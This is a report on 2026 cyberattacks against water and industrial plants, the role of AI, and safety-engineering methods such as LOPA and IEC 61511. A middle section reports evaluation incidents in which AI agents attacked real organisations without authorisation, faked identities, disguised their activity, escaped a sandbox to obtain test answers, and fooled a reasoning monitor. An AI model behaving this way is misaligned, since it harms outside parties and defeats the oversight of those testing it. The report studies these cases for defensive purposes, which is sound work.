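American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was likely behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). They had not reached a definitive conclusion. The Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump dismissed the suggestion and blamed Minnesota's government, while the state's governor, Tim Walz, blamed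 Iran. As of 12 August, the US government had not officially named a culprit, and neither Iran nor the CyberAv3ngers group had claimed responsibility.

Minnesota's investigators noted that the incidents there were similar in timing and equipment, but they had not established that one attacker was behind them all. Unit 42's later research into CyberAv3ngers covers water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain from February 2025 to August 2026. It makes the group a strong suspect in the July incidents but does not prove that it was responsible.

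Officials have not said that AI played any part in the July attacks, and the FBI's alert does not mention it. Alec Davison, the WaterISAC analyst, described "low sophisticated tactics" against controllers that often had weak passwords or none. An ordinary program can repeat one simple change on a hundred devices, as programs have done for decades, so the number of victims in two days does not by itself suggest that the attackers used AI.

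Contractors also help explain the scale. The FBI noticed that outside firms had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which may let an attacker who succeeds at one customer succeed at the next. IntelFusions reports that the suspected group spent 18 months building up more than 65 rented servers, which it equipped with commercial engineering software, and that it probed 16 organisations in a single coordinated sweep in November 2025.

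The attackers may still have used AI, since a model that helped someone choose targets or write a short program would leave little trace on a controller in Braham. On 20 November IntelFusions reported that Iranian hackers of industrial systems had started using AI in their work. It identified them as GreenJuliett, which The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign* (2026) lists as another name for CyberAv3ngers. If the group attacked the water systems in July, it may already have been using AI, but a report from November cannot establish that. For now, the July attacks are best classified as attacks on exposed equipment, with the role of AI unknown.

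### Does expertise still limit attackers?

Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, thinks AI has removed the main obstacle for attackers. "The barrier that used to be expertise is now time," he told Greig after the August advisory, adding that the time was getting shorter. He sees the reconnaissance that the agencies described as the first half of an operation to cause damage, and thinks the second half takes little effort once the first is done. Frenos sells security testing for industrial systems, so it gains if plant owners believe him.

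Others point out that attackers never needed AI to use a default password. WaterISAC's description of the July attacks supports this, as do the Unitronics attacks of 2023, which predate capable agents. Dragos partly agrees. It says the AI intrusions it has observed depend on familiar weaknesses, and it criticises "fear and hype" about autonomous attacks on infrastructure. But it also thinks attackers now need less knowledge of industrial systems, because the model supplied that knowledge in Monterrey.

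Dragos also has a commercial interest, since it sells monitoring for industrial networks and concludes that owners need such monitoring because prevention alone is becoming inadequate. WaterISAC does not profit from fear in the same way, although it was recruiting members after the attacks. The two positions do not divide clearly by commercial interest, since both Frenos and Dragos have something to sell to a worried plant owner.

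Few people have argued outright that the knowledge needed to cause physical harm is still rare. Hanrahan came close when he called expertise the scarce resource in the Polish attack. Chris Hughes, who operates water plants in a small Vermont town, is among those who think it might be difficult to poison water remotely, but talking to security specialists has made him consider other kinds of damage.

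The word "expertise" covers several skills, and the evidence differs for each. In the Monterrey intrusion, AI did most of the work of breaking into an office network. For writing software that manipulates a controller, the evidence is a statement by five government agencies, with some support from Forescout's experiment. None of these cases shows AI giving an attacker knowledge of how a process fails and how its safeguards respond. Proctor's first claim is therefore well supported for computers and plausible for controllers. His claim that the second half is easy holds for an attacker who wants to stop a pump, but one who wants a reactor to burst still has to get past the safety system and the relief valve, and nothing observed in 2026 suggests that this has become easy.

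How much process knowledge an attacker needs also depends on the target. In October 2026, according to The Hacker News, attackers interfered with refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets, apparently to spoil the food, and investigators have implicated the same Iranian group. Knowing that food spoils in a warm freezer takes no special expertise, so the scarcity of experts gives simple sites like these little protection, with or without AI. It protects a chemical plant better, because the consequences of a wrong command there depend on the reaction, the equipment and the safeguards. The difference lies in the process, not the hardware. Water Technology's *FBI issues water infrastructure cyber-attack warning* points out that the controllers attacked at the water systems are also common in chemical plants.

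Attacks increased during a war, while AI was also improving, so the increase alone cannot show how much the war or AI contributed. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology said of American water systems, "We've been prey, we just didn't have predators with an appetite for water". If he is right, the weaknesses had existed for years and the motive changed in 2026.

### Evidence that could settle the question

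The two views lead to different expectations about future intrusions.

| What to measure | If expertise no longer limits attackers | If it still does | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from entry to physical effect at a segmented plant | Hours or days, even for newcomers | Weeks or months, except for experienced teams | 11 days for a capable team in Poland; in Monterrey, hours to find the interface but no effect |
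| Results of groups without industrial skills | Some succeed at well-protected plants | They succeed only where devices are exposed | The Monterrey intruder failed at a password |
| Kind of effect | Some attackers push a process past its limits and its safeguards | Mostly lockouts and shutdowns | Lockouts, flooding and lost pressure; safety functions disabled at one site |
| Security of the victims | A growing share had sound basic protection | Nearly all had exposed devices or weak passwords | Exposed devices in the July attacks |

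The time between entry and effect is informative only at plants where an intruder has to cross from one network to another. At an exposed waterworks, the effect can follow entry within minutes, as it could have in 2023. Idle periods also distort the figure. CyberAv3ngers had rented some of its servers more than two years before the government revealed its campaign, but that delay is weak evidence of how long the work took. A better measure would start when intruders begin exploring a plant and exclude the time they were idle.

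Success by an unskilled group would be the most telling evidence. A single clear case at a well-protected chemical plant would refute the view that a lack of expertise still keeps such groups out. But unskilled groups are difficult to identify, because an intruder who uses AI well can look like an expert, and a skilled one can choose crude methods. Dragos could judge the Monterrey intruder's knowledge only because Gambit had recovered so much of the intruder's material.

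A failed attempt is weaker evidence than a successful one, and the Monterrey case is only one attempt. If newcomers succeeded one time in ten, it would take 29 independent attempts for the probability that all of them failed to drop below the usual 5 percent threshold (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047).

Comparing the same group before and after it adopted AI would help separate ability from motive. CyberAv3ngers is a candidate because researchers have followed it since 2023. Since then, it has gone from putting political messages on one manufacturer's screens to changing the programs on several manufacturers' controllers. According to IntelFusions, one of its workstations gained software for another type of industrial system roughly every month between March and June 2026. AI may have helped, but so may a wartime budget and more staff, and the software itself was standard. To distinguish between these explanations,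 investigators would need to know when the group began using AI and for which tasks.

The companies that run AI models are in the best position to find out whether an attacker used one, because they can see what their users ask for. They can't see those requests when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Investigators would then depend on attackers' mistakes, such as leaving 350 files where a security company could find them.

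## AI agents that exceed their task, and agents installed in plants

Every real intrusion described so far involved a person who wanted to break in. But in the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked outside systems without anyone asking them to.

### The disclosures of summer 2026

AISI, the government institute, ran one cyber security evaluation 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it turned off the developers' misuse filters to see what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised, against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious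 case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine runs, about one in five of the 43 that used it. This rate is a poor estimate of how often the model misbehaves. One agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

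AISI thinks the agents overstepped because they kept looking for a way to finish a hard task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in others the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real.

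OpenAI's models went further. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that they had escaped a test environment without direct internet access and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to their test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately shared discoveries and divided up the work. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

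Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations in 6 of about 141,000 test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic at first thought that the models had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. It had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

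In a longer assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew much of that explanation. The model Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but still downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation despite considerable evidence that it was not. When Anthropic recreated that situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave on a real network.

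None of these accounts mentions an industrial system, but Anthropic has not named the organisations that its models entered. Nor has it described the 9,000 or so internet targets that one model scanned before breaking into a company's application. Many owners leave industrial controllers exposed to the internet, so a scan that wide could have reached one without anybody knowing.

### Why the same conduct matters more near a plant

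According to OpenAI, the agents used an internal software server so heavily that it failed on 4 July, although they weren't attacking it. An old industrial controller can be much easier to overload. One small processor may handle both its messages and its control loop, and its designers may have assumed that only a few known machines would ever contact it. A scan sends messages to every device it can find, so an agent could disrupt a fragile controller without breaking into it or even knowing it was there. The controller might slow down, restart or stop. If the controller on the steam valve stopped with the valve partly open, nothing would regulate the pressure until an operator or the SIS acted.

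There is also less time to correct a mistake in a plant. The malicious code in AISI's case had no effect on the project until a maintainer accepted it, whereas a controller carries out a valid command at once. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had already been active for three days. Anthropic's runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Most industrial networks also have no monitoring, according to Dragos' figures.

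Confusion between a simulation and the real thing is a particular danger in industry, because engineers routinely test on simulated plants. An agent that thinks it is opening a simulated steam valve has little reason to be careful. Security researchers also prefer to work on copies, because OT has strict timing requirements and little tolerance for downtime. *Human-Aware Multi-Agent Cyber Defense for Distributed Nuclear Operational Technology Systems* (Rodiles Delgado, Alanis Komiyama and colleagues) describes a research system in which AI agents look for weaknesses in simulated small nuclear reactors. The agents cannot change even the simulated system without explicit authorisation. This design is sensible, but it protects a real reactor only if the simulation has no connection to one. Anthropic believed that its test environments were isolated, but because of one wrong setting they were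 not.

### What plants have installed, and who has the last word

A company that installs AI in its plant gives the AI access on purpose. The main safety question is then how much the AI may do without a person's approval.

The longest-running public example is at a Japanese plant owned by ENEOS Materials, which makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Conventional controls had not handled two valves on a distillation column well, so operators adjusted them by hand. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports that an AI controller ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 without operator intervention. ENEOS and the supplier, Yokogawa, say the controller cut steam use by 40 percent. ENEOS adopted it in March 2023 and was still using it in December 2025.

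That controller learned by trial and error how to adjust the column. It is not a language model, and it cannot search a network for another route to its goal. The incidents of July 2026 are therefore of little use in judging it, and its good record is weak evidence of how a language model would behave in the same control room.

Suppliers now offer products with a wider role, which they call agents or describe as autonomous. In June, Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announced a system for the petrochemical company Borouge International. In September, Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations* described four agents that look for production problems and help staff resolve them. On 1 December, Cassels's *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering,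 production software* (2026) reported that Emerson was adding agent features to its chemical process software. These announcements are evidence of what a plant can buy, but not of how many plants use these products or how well they work.

Operators usually keep final control over the AI. In some plants, it only advises. Chemical Industry Journal's *The best AI deployments in chemicals need humans in the lead* describes models that detect fouled equipment or heat leaks, after which the control-room operator decides what to change. Other systems act unless an operator intervenes. The consultancy BCG says that an agent at a Middle Eastern petrochemical company automatically applies the settings that a model calculates to be most profitable, and that operators can override it. BCG credits the system with $8 to $15 of extra gross margin per tonne.

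The two arrangements differ most when the operator is too busy to respond. An AI that needs approval to raise the vessel's pressure will leave it unchanged, while one that can act unless someone objects will raise it.

Some suppliers add limits that do not depend on an operator's attention. Chemical Processing's *AI on the Plant Floor Is Not What You Think It Is* describes a system that runs on the plant's control network with no internet connection and shows its decisions on a display beside the operator's screen. Engineers can program bounds it may not exceed, and it returns control to the operator when it does not recognise a product. Anthropic is testing a similar idea in a specification for language-model agents that operate laboratory and factory equipment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, the specification can include limits such as a robot arm's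 maximum speed. TechRadar's *Anthropic reveals its view of how AI agents should interact* quotes the company as saying that Claude handles hardware in an "exploratory manner, much as a scientist would". That approach suits a microscope, but experimenting with higher temperatures in a reactor could be dangerous.

An agent that writes controller code could have more influence than one that adjusts settings, because code can change the limits on those settings. Rodiles Delgado and colleagues cite a research system in which several agents write and check programs for PLCs. CISA expects suppliers to sell devices whose AI can modify control. Engineers can test code for as long as they like before loading it, which they can't do with a live adjustment, but they lose this advantage if the plant lets the agent load its own code.

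It is hard to say how far plants have adopted AI agents. Schneider Electric, which sells automation, surveyed 400 executives in energy and chemicals, and their companies averaged 3.52 on a scale from 0 for no autonomy to 5 for full autonomy. At level 3, a system corrects known faults within programmed limits, and at level 4 it makes some decisions itself, such as switching to a spare pump. Ordinary automation can do both, so the score does not measure the use of AI. Sundeep Ravande, whose company supplies software to such plants, told Chemical Processing that many of his customers still use paper, binders and walkie-talkies.

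None of these accounts describes an accident or near miss caused by an installed agent. They come almost entirely from suppliers, consultants and satisfied customers, who have little reason to publicise one. Plants may also fail to notice an agent's mistakes. If an operator accepts a bad recommendation and a batch is spoiled, the plant may blame poor raw material, much as the owner of the small Polish heat plant first blamed contractors for an attack.

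### The government guidance of December 2025

In joint guidance, CISA and its partner agencies are stricter about language models than about other AI. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can produce plausible but false information. For AI in general, CISA advises owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes control logic, CISA recommends that certain triggers, such as a safety threshold or a second sensor's reading, require a person to intervene.

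CISA's voluntary guidance also says that every process that uses AI should be able to fall back on conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output must become before the plant switches, and their emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace a failed AI system. To keep attackers from getting into the plant through the AI, CISA prefers designs that send data out to the AI without giving it standing access to the control network. It also asks owners to log the AI's actions under its own identity so that investigators can distinguish them from an operator's.

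Human oversight helps, but less than it might seem, because operators can miss an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent recommends a dangerous pressure once a year (an invented figure). If operators missed one in ten of these recommendations, as HSE assumes they do with alarms, one would get through every ten years on average. They might miss more, because an alarm alerts them to a problem, whereas a recommendation from a system that has been right for months gives them little reason to suspect one.

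CISA proposes that operators ask the AI to explain its output, but Anthropic's investigation gives a reason not to rely on this. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. According to Anthropic, it would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. A tired operator could be persuaded in the same way. CISA also suggests checking the AI's output against a separate sensor or against what staff can see, hear or feel at the equipment. This is safer because the AI's explanation cannot change the sensor's reading.

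### The case for giving AI more to do

People also make mistakes, and HSE's figure of one in ten is for operators without AI. Axel Lorenz, who runs Siemens' process automation business, told Chemical Processing that operators still spend much of their time watching screens, acknowledging alarms and looking up procedures. He favours systems that recognise an upset and carry out a procedure approved in advance. Such a system might well do better than a person in a serious upset, but it would not need a language model, and engineers could test each procedure beforehand.

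Earlier fault detection is probably the strongest argument for AI, because it carries little risk. If a model detects fouling in a heat exchanger weeks before an alarm would sound, staff can clean the exchanger during a planned stop. A false detection would only waste an inspection. Shah (2026) adds in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety* that AI can speed up the follow-up of safety problems and leave staff more time in the field. At the alumina plant, faster repair of the leaking relief valves might have improved safety more than better pressure control.

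The published benefits are mostly in steam use, product quality and profit, which do not establish that a system is safe. The ENEOS trial lasted 840 hours. A controller would have to run for about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a dangerous failure to show from operation alone, with 95 percent confidence, that it reaches HSE's ceiling for ordinary control systems (one such failure in 100,000 hours). No new technology can meet that standard through operating experience, so engineers rely on limits and separate safeguards that hold whatever the controller does.

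### How much of this carries over to plants

The evidence that agents can exceed their task is strong. Three organisations reported it in their own tests, even though it embarrassed them, and the agents affected real companies and people. In a separate analysis, AISI found a milder pattern that fits these reports. Every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on cyber security tests, with no clear link to how capable the model was.

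There is much weaker evidence that an agent installed in a plant would do this. In all of the incidents, the testers had told the agents to break into something and had removed the product's normal safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to attack. An agent that recommends set points has no such instruction, and many of its tasks have an easy, permitted answer.

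Security testing is the industrial use that most closely resembles the conditions of July. A company that uses an agent to test its office network tells it to break in and may give it a goal it cannot reach by permitted means. The office network is often connected to the plant, and Claude found such a connection unprompted in the Monterrey intrusion. Before such a test, the owner should therefore block the agent's route to the plant rather than rely on an instruction to stay out.

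## Which safeguards still work when controllers are compromised

Blocking an agent's route to the plant will sometimes fail, perhaps because a firewall is misconfigured or a contractor has added an unrecorded connection. An owner therefore needs to know what would happen if an intruder or a stray agent reached the controllers. Process engineers already have a method for estimating how often accidents will happen when safeguards fail. It also works for attacks, provided the engineers assume that any safeguard the intruder can reprogram provides no protection.

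### How often the vessel would burst

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) starts with an initiating event, such as a control failure, and multiplies its frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails:

accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safeguard does not work when the process needs it. Primatech, an American process safety consultancy, describes layer of protection analysis (LOPA) as a simplified method, usually intended to be accurate only to an order of magnitude. A company compares the estimated accident frequency with the frequency it will tolerate, such as one fatal accident in 100,000 years from a given scenario, and adds protection if the estimate is too high.

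When that protection is an SIS, engineers specify its required reliability as a safety integrity level (SIL). For a safeguard needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 means a PFD of at least 0.01 and less than 0.1, according to Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors. Each higher level lowers both limits by a factor of ten, so the lower limit is 0.001 for SIL 2, 0.0001 for SIL 3 and 0.00001 for SIL 4.

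This example uses the steam-heated vessel again, with invented figures. The control system fails and drives up the pressure once every ten years on average, which is close to the best rate HSE lets a company claim for ordinary controls. The operator fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten. The SIS and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred.

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 accidents a year

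The vessel would burst once in a million years on average. Nobody could confirm that rate by watching one vessel, but among 10,000 such vessels, about one would burst every century.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. Primatech's rules also require a safeguard to be independent of the initiating event, so an alarm that runs on the failed controller gets no credit. If a single cause can disable two layers, the analyst may count only one of them.

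### The same vessel under attack

A cyberattack is a shared cause of this kind. Automation World's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Industrial Safety Systems* calls cyber vulnerabilities a significant potential source of common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail together. Suppose an intruder controls every programmable layer and tries to burst the vessel. The operator's screen may show a normal pressure and the SIS may never trip, so the analyst has to set the PFDs of the operator's response and the SIS to 1. The relief valve's PFD is still 0.01 because the valve is mechanical, made of a spring and a metal plug.

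| Initiating event | Alarm and operator | SIS | Relief valve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control failure, 0.1 a year | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | One accident in a million years |
| Attack on every programmable layer | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | One attack in 100 ends in an accident |
| Attack that cannot reach the SIS | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | One attack in 10,000 ends in an accident |

This section covers only attacks in which the attacker has already taken over the ordinary controls and wants to destroy the vessel. It excludes break-ins that end at a login page, as in Monterrey.

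If such an attack happened once in 1,000 years at a given plant, and only the relief valve could be relied on, the vessel would burst once in 100,000 years. That is just within the tolerable frequency in Primatech's example. But in a country with 1,000 similar plants, that rate of attack amounts to one a year. If each plant also had an SIS that the intruder could not reach, there could be 100 attacks a year across the country and each vessel's burst frequency would still be tolerable.

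AI agents could raise the number of attacks by making each one cheaper. Bursts would increase in proportion, whichever safeguards the vessel had. An independent SIS with a PFD of 0.01 would still divide their frequency by 100, so if attacks became ten times as frequent, a plant with this SIS would have a tenth as many bursts as a plant without one had before the increase.

If the number of attacks doubled every year, the increase would cancel a fixed risk reduction factor of 100 in less than seven years. The spring in a relief valve works equally well however skilled the attacker is, but a password or firewall becomes less effective as attackers improve. If a barrier that stopped nine attackers in ten stops only half of them once they have better tools, its factor falls from ten to two, and the owner may not find out.

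### An SIS that is only partly separate

Few plants match the second or third row of the table exactly. The ordinary control system and the SIS often exchange data, so an intruder who controls the first has some chance of reaching the second. If that chance is *q*, and the SIS and the relief valve each have a PFD of 0.01 as before, the share of attacks that end in an accident is:

0.01 × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.01)

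The first term in the bracket covers intruders who reach the SIS, and the second covers those who don't reach it but attack when it happens to be broken. When *q* is zero, one attack in 10,000 succeeds. When *q* is 1 percent, the success rate roughly doubles, to one in 5,000. At 10 percent it is about one in 900, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from intruders who reach the SIS.

At that point, more reliable hardware helps very little. Replacing the safety instrumented system (SIS) with one that fails a tenth as often would reduce accidents from attacks by about 7 percent, while halving the chance that an attack crosses over to the SIS would reduce them by about 45 percent. A high safety integrity level (SIL) therefore gives little assurance against an attack unless the system is also hard to reach.

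*Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) analyzes the general case, in which an attacker may also start at the SIS and move from there to the control system. It shows that above a certain probability of compromise, no SIS can meet the target, even one whose hardware never fails. In the example, suppose attacks come once a century and the company tolerates one accident in 100,000 years. Then no more than one attack in 1,000 may cause an accident. With a relief valve that fails one time in 100, no SIL is high enough to meet that limit once *q*, the probability of compromise, exceeds 10 percent.

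Tantawy and colleagues also found that ordinary LOPA underestimates how reliable the SIS must be, even if no attacker can compromise the SIS itself. The usual calculation omits the extra demands on the SIS that an attacker creates by taking over the control system.

### Limits of the calculation

Tantawy and colleagues had no agreed data on how often deliberate attacks occur, although such data exist for equipment failures. They estimated a 3.3 percent chance that a direct attack would compromise the control system in their own test setup, a simulated reactor with real control equipment at Qatar University. They based the estimate on their own security testing and a public database of flaws, offered it only as an illustration, and noted that researchers still dispute how to assign such numbers.

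The share of attacks that end in an accident is more useful than the accident frequency because an owner can calculate the share from equipment records without knowing how many attackers there are. The share also allows a fair comparison between two designs, since both would face the same attackers.

A PFD also holds only for the demands a device was designed for. Engineers size a relief valve for the upsets they expect, and an intruder may produce a worse one. Primatech advises companies to assume higher failure rates for valves and sensors in fouling or corrosive service. HSE adds that the integrity of simpler safety systems depends critically on how often staff test them. The average PFD of a device with hidden faults is roughly half its failure rate multiplied by the time between tests. A valve that jams unnoticed once in 50 years on average has a PFD of 0.01 if staff test it every year,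 and 0.05 if they test it every five years. With five years between tests, one attack in 20 would burst the vessel, compared with one in 100 with yearly tests.

For some hazards, no relief valve or other mechanical safeguard could prevent an accident, so any attack that gets past the programmable layers can cause one. The owner depends on keeping attackers from reaching the safety instrumented system (SIS) or on changing the process.

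Companies also make mistakes in ordinary LOPA, which does not consider intruders. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, fuel storage companies sent HSE their analyses of tank overflows. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009), in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, examined seven of these in detail. Most used some data that were inappropriate or very uncertain, and some handled the dependencies between initiating events and safeguards inconsistently. Some split a human error into several steps and multiplied the probabilities as if they were unrelated, which can make a mistake look far rarer than it is. Only one included a test of how much changing an input changed the result.

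The sample is small and old, and Chambers and colleagues accepted the companies' information without checking it. Still, an analyst who misses the link between two steps done by the same person may easily miss a data cable between two controllers. A simple check is to set every programmable layer's PFD to 1 and see whether the resulting risk is still tolerable.

### The security assessment in IEC 61511

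Since 2016, the international standard for an SIS has required owners to consider attackers. *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016* (Cusimano and Gale, 2018) explains the two clauses that set this requirement. The first requires a security risk assessment of the SIS and every device connected to it, covering design, commissioning, operation and maintenance. The assessment must describe the threats, the weaknesses they could exploit, the possible consequences and their likelihood, and any further protection the system needs. The second requires a design with "the necessary resilience against the identified security risks".

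The standard leaves the method to the owner and refers to other documents, which total 479 pages. Cusimano and Gale, of the engineering firm aeSolutions, recommend a cyber process hazard analysis, or cyber PHA. Assessors first agree on the scope. They then visit the site and, without disturbing the SIS, record how it is actually connected and look for weaknesses. Next, staff from operations, engineering, IT and safety hold a workshop to build scenarios, each with an attacker, a weakness and a consequence. They score each scenario for severity and likelihood, and the company lists the repairs needed, with the highest risks first.

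The site visit may be the most valuable part. Cusimano and Gale reject assessments that rely on interviews and a questionnaire, because these can miss connections that nobody on site knows about. A wrong network drawing would make *q* look like zero when it is not.

They call the method proven but give no price and no figures for incidents or weaknesses before and after its use. The main cost is probably staff time, since the work needs people who rarely work together. Control Global's *Secure the SIS* lists four technical domains (IT, enterprise, process control and safety systems) that often have different staff.

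The likelihood score is the weakest part of the procedure. Cusimano and Gale acknowledge that no database of attack frequencies exists and that workshop teams can only rank threats against one another. They argue that this is enough to start with, as it is for Olympic Games security planners. Ranking helps a company decide what to repair first, but it cannot show that the risk is tolerable. The scores can also go out of date long before the next review, since companies typically revisit their hazard studies every five years.

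The requirement has not changed since AI agents appeared. The collection that the standards body IEC published in February still contains the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 with a 2017 amendment (IEC, 2026). According to IEC, a draft revision of the broader standard on which IEC 61511 builds sets security requirements only for the hazard and risk analysis and otherwise refers readers to separate security standards. Bassett (2025) reports in *Established Standards Help Secure the Functional Safety Lifecycle* that 2024 guidance from the International Society of Automation, an engineers' association, covers cyber security in every phase of a safety system's life.

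### Reviewing hazard studies for safeguards without software

Chemical companies already have long lists of possible accidents from hazard and operability studies. In these studies, a team goes through the plant section by section, asks what would happen if the pressure, flow or temperature went wrong, and writes down the causes, consequences and safeguards. *Security process hazard analysis review* (Marszal, 2016) proposes going through this list again with an intruder in mind.

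For each scenario, the analyst asks whether someone in control of the plant's computers could cause it. If so, the analyst checks whether the intruder could also defeat each safeguard, and drops the scenario after finding one the intruder could not. Control loops, alarms that rely on an operator and programmable safety functions are all treated as safeguards the intruder could defeat. If no other safeguard remains and the consequence is serious, the company can add one that contains no software or raise the security of that part of its network to match the consequence.

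The added safeguard may be a relief valve, a mechanical device that stops a turbine from overspeeding, or a hardwired trip. A hardwired trip does the same job as a programmable safety function but uses only analogue parts. On the vessel, a second pressure sensor would feed a relay, which would cut the power holding the steam shut-off valve open. ISA considers safety systems that use no digital signals invulnerable to cyberattack and leaves them out of its cybersecurity guidance.

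A hardwired trip normally closes the same valve as the SIS, so if that valve sticks, both fail. Under LOPA rules, the trip therefore adds little protection against ordinary faults, because the valve is often the part most likely to fail. The trip adds a great deal of protection against an intruder who controls the SIS. If its sensor, relay and valve together fail one time in 100, the intruder's attack on the vessel succeeds one time in 100.

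The review's inventors say it is cheap because it reuses a study the company has already paid for. James McGlone, who developed the method further with Marszal, calls it "practical and inexpensive" in an interview with ISA. Marszal also describes the mechanical safeguards as common and inexpensive, but neither gives prices. Marszal expects the alternative, reaching the top of the four levels in the security standard IEC 62443, to require difficult and expensive changes to equipment and working practices at most plants.

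That scale has another drawback now that attackers have AI. As Marszal summarises it, level 2 protects against people with simple means, few resources and generic skills, and level 3 against people with sophisticated means and skills specific to industrial systems. If an AI agent supplies those industrial skills to people in the first group, a network built to level 2 could face attackers it was never meant to stop, even though nothing in the plant has changed.

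There is little evidence that security PHA review works. Marszal said in 2016 that companies were adopting it very rapidly, and *Leveraging Existing PHA Studies to Assess Cybersecurity Risk* (2021), a conference paper, called it proven. Neither source gives data on accidents or attacks. In *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (2019), Marszal and McGlone argue that cyberattacks have done so little physical damage because of mechanical safeguards. This may be true of some cases, but it is hard to test. The intruders in Saudi Arabia never pushed the process towards its limits, so their attack did not test the plant's relief valves. Marszal and McGlone both work for Kenexis, a consultancy that advises companies on such safeguards.

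A more serious objection is that the review treats a mechanical safeguard as perfect. It would drop the vessel from the list once the analyst reached the relief valve, although one attack in 100 would still burst the vessel. Marszal and McGlone write that in a plant designed by their method, an attacker with full access to every terminal "would not be able to do any physical damage". This is wrong, because a relief valve's PFD is above zero. One mechanical layer may be enough if the consequence is a ruined pump, but if many people could die, the company should put the PFDs of the remaining safeguards back into the LOPA formula and decide whether it needs a second layer.

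The review also misses whatever the original study missed. Hazard teams generally consider one failure at a time, but an intruder can cause several at once. McGlone says in *How to Quickly Determine if Safety Functions are Vulnerable* that companies still need their normal security assessments.

Supporters of the two methods criticise each other's work more than the difference between the methods justifies. Marszal and McGlone complain that cyber PHAs study the control equipment instead of the process, and the 2021 paper says that such studies often lead companies to buy more security than they need. But the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, an industry group, describes a cyber PHA that also looks for scenarios in which an attacker could both cause the event and defeat every barrier. A company could use the review to find the accidents that matter and the site visit to find out how exposed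 the SIS is.

### Designing for a successful break-in

In cyber-informed engineering, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Department of Energy, engineers consider attacks when they design the equipment. The preferred remedies are to eliminate the hazard, substitute something less dangerous or build in an engineered control. Policies and procedures rank lower because they are less effective, though cheap.

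Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* deliberately offers questions for each phase of a system's life, from concept to retirement, rather than a step-by-step procedure. An engineer choosing a pump, for instance, might ask what the worst command to it could do and whether a smaller pump would make that harmless. The laboratory also has a stricter variant for the most serious consequences. 1898 & Co.'s *Transforming Critical Infrastructure Security With Cyber Informed Engineering* explains that this variant assumes a capable attacker can get past the outer defences. That is sensible for a plant meant to run for decades, since nobody can predict how well a firewall bought today will withstand the AI agents of 2040.

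In September 2025 the laboratory added a database of engineered controls, and *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) describes in 18 pages a process for analysing a system. Both should help with the most common difficulty of question-based methods, which is that the result depends on who answers the questions, since a team that does not know how its process can fail will not learn this from a questionnaire.

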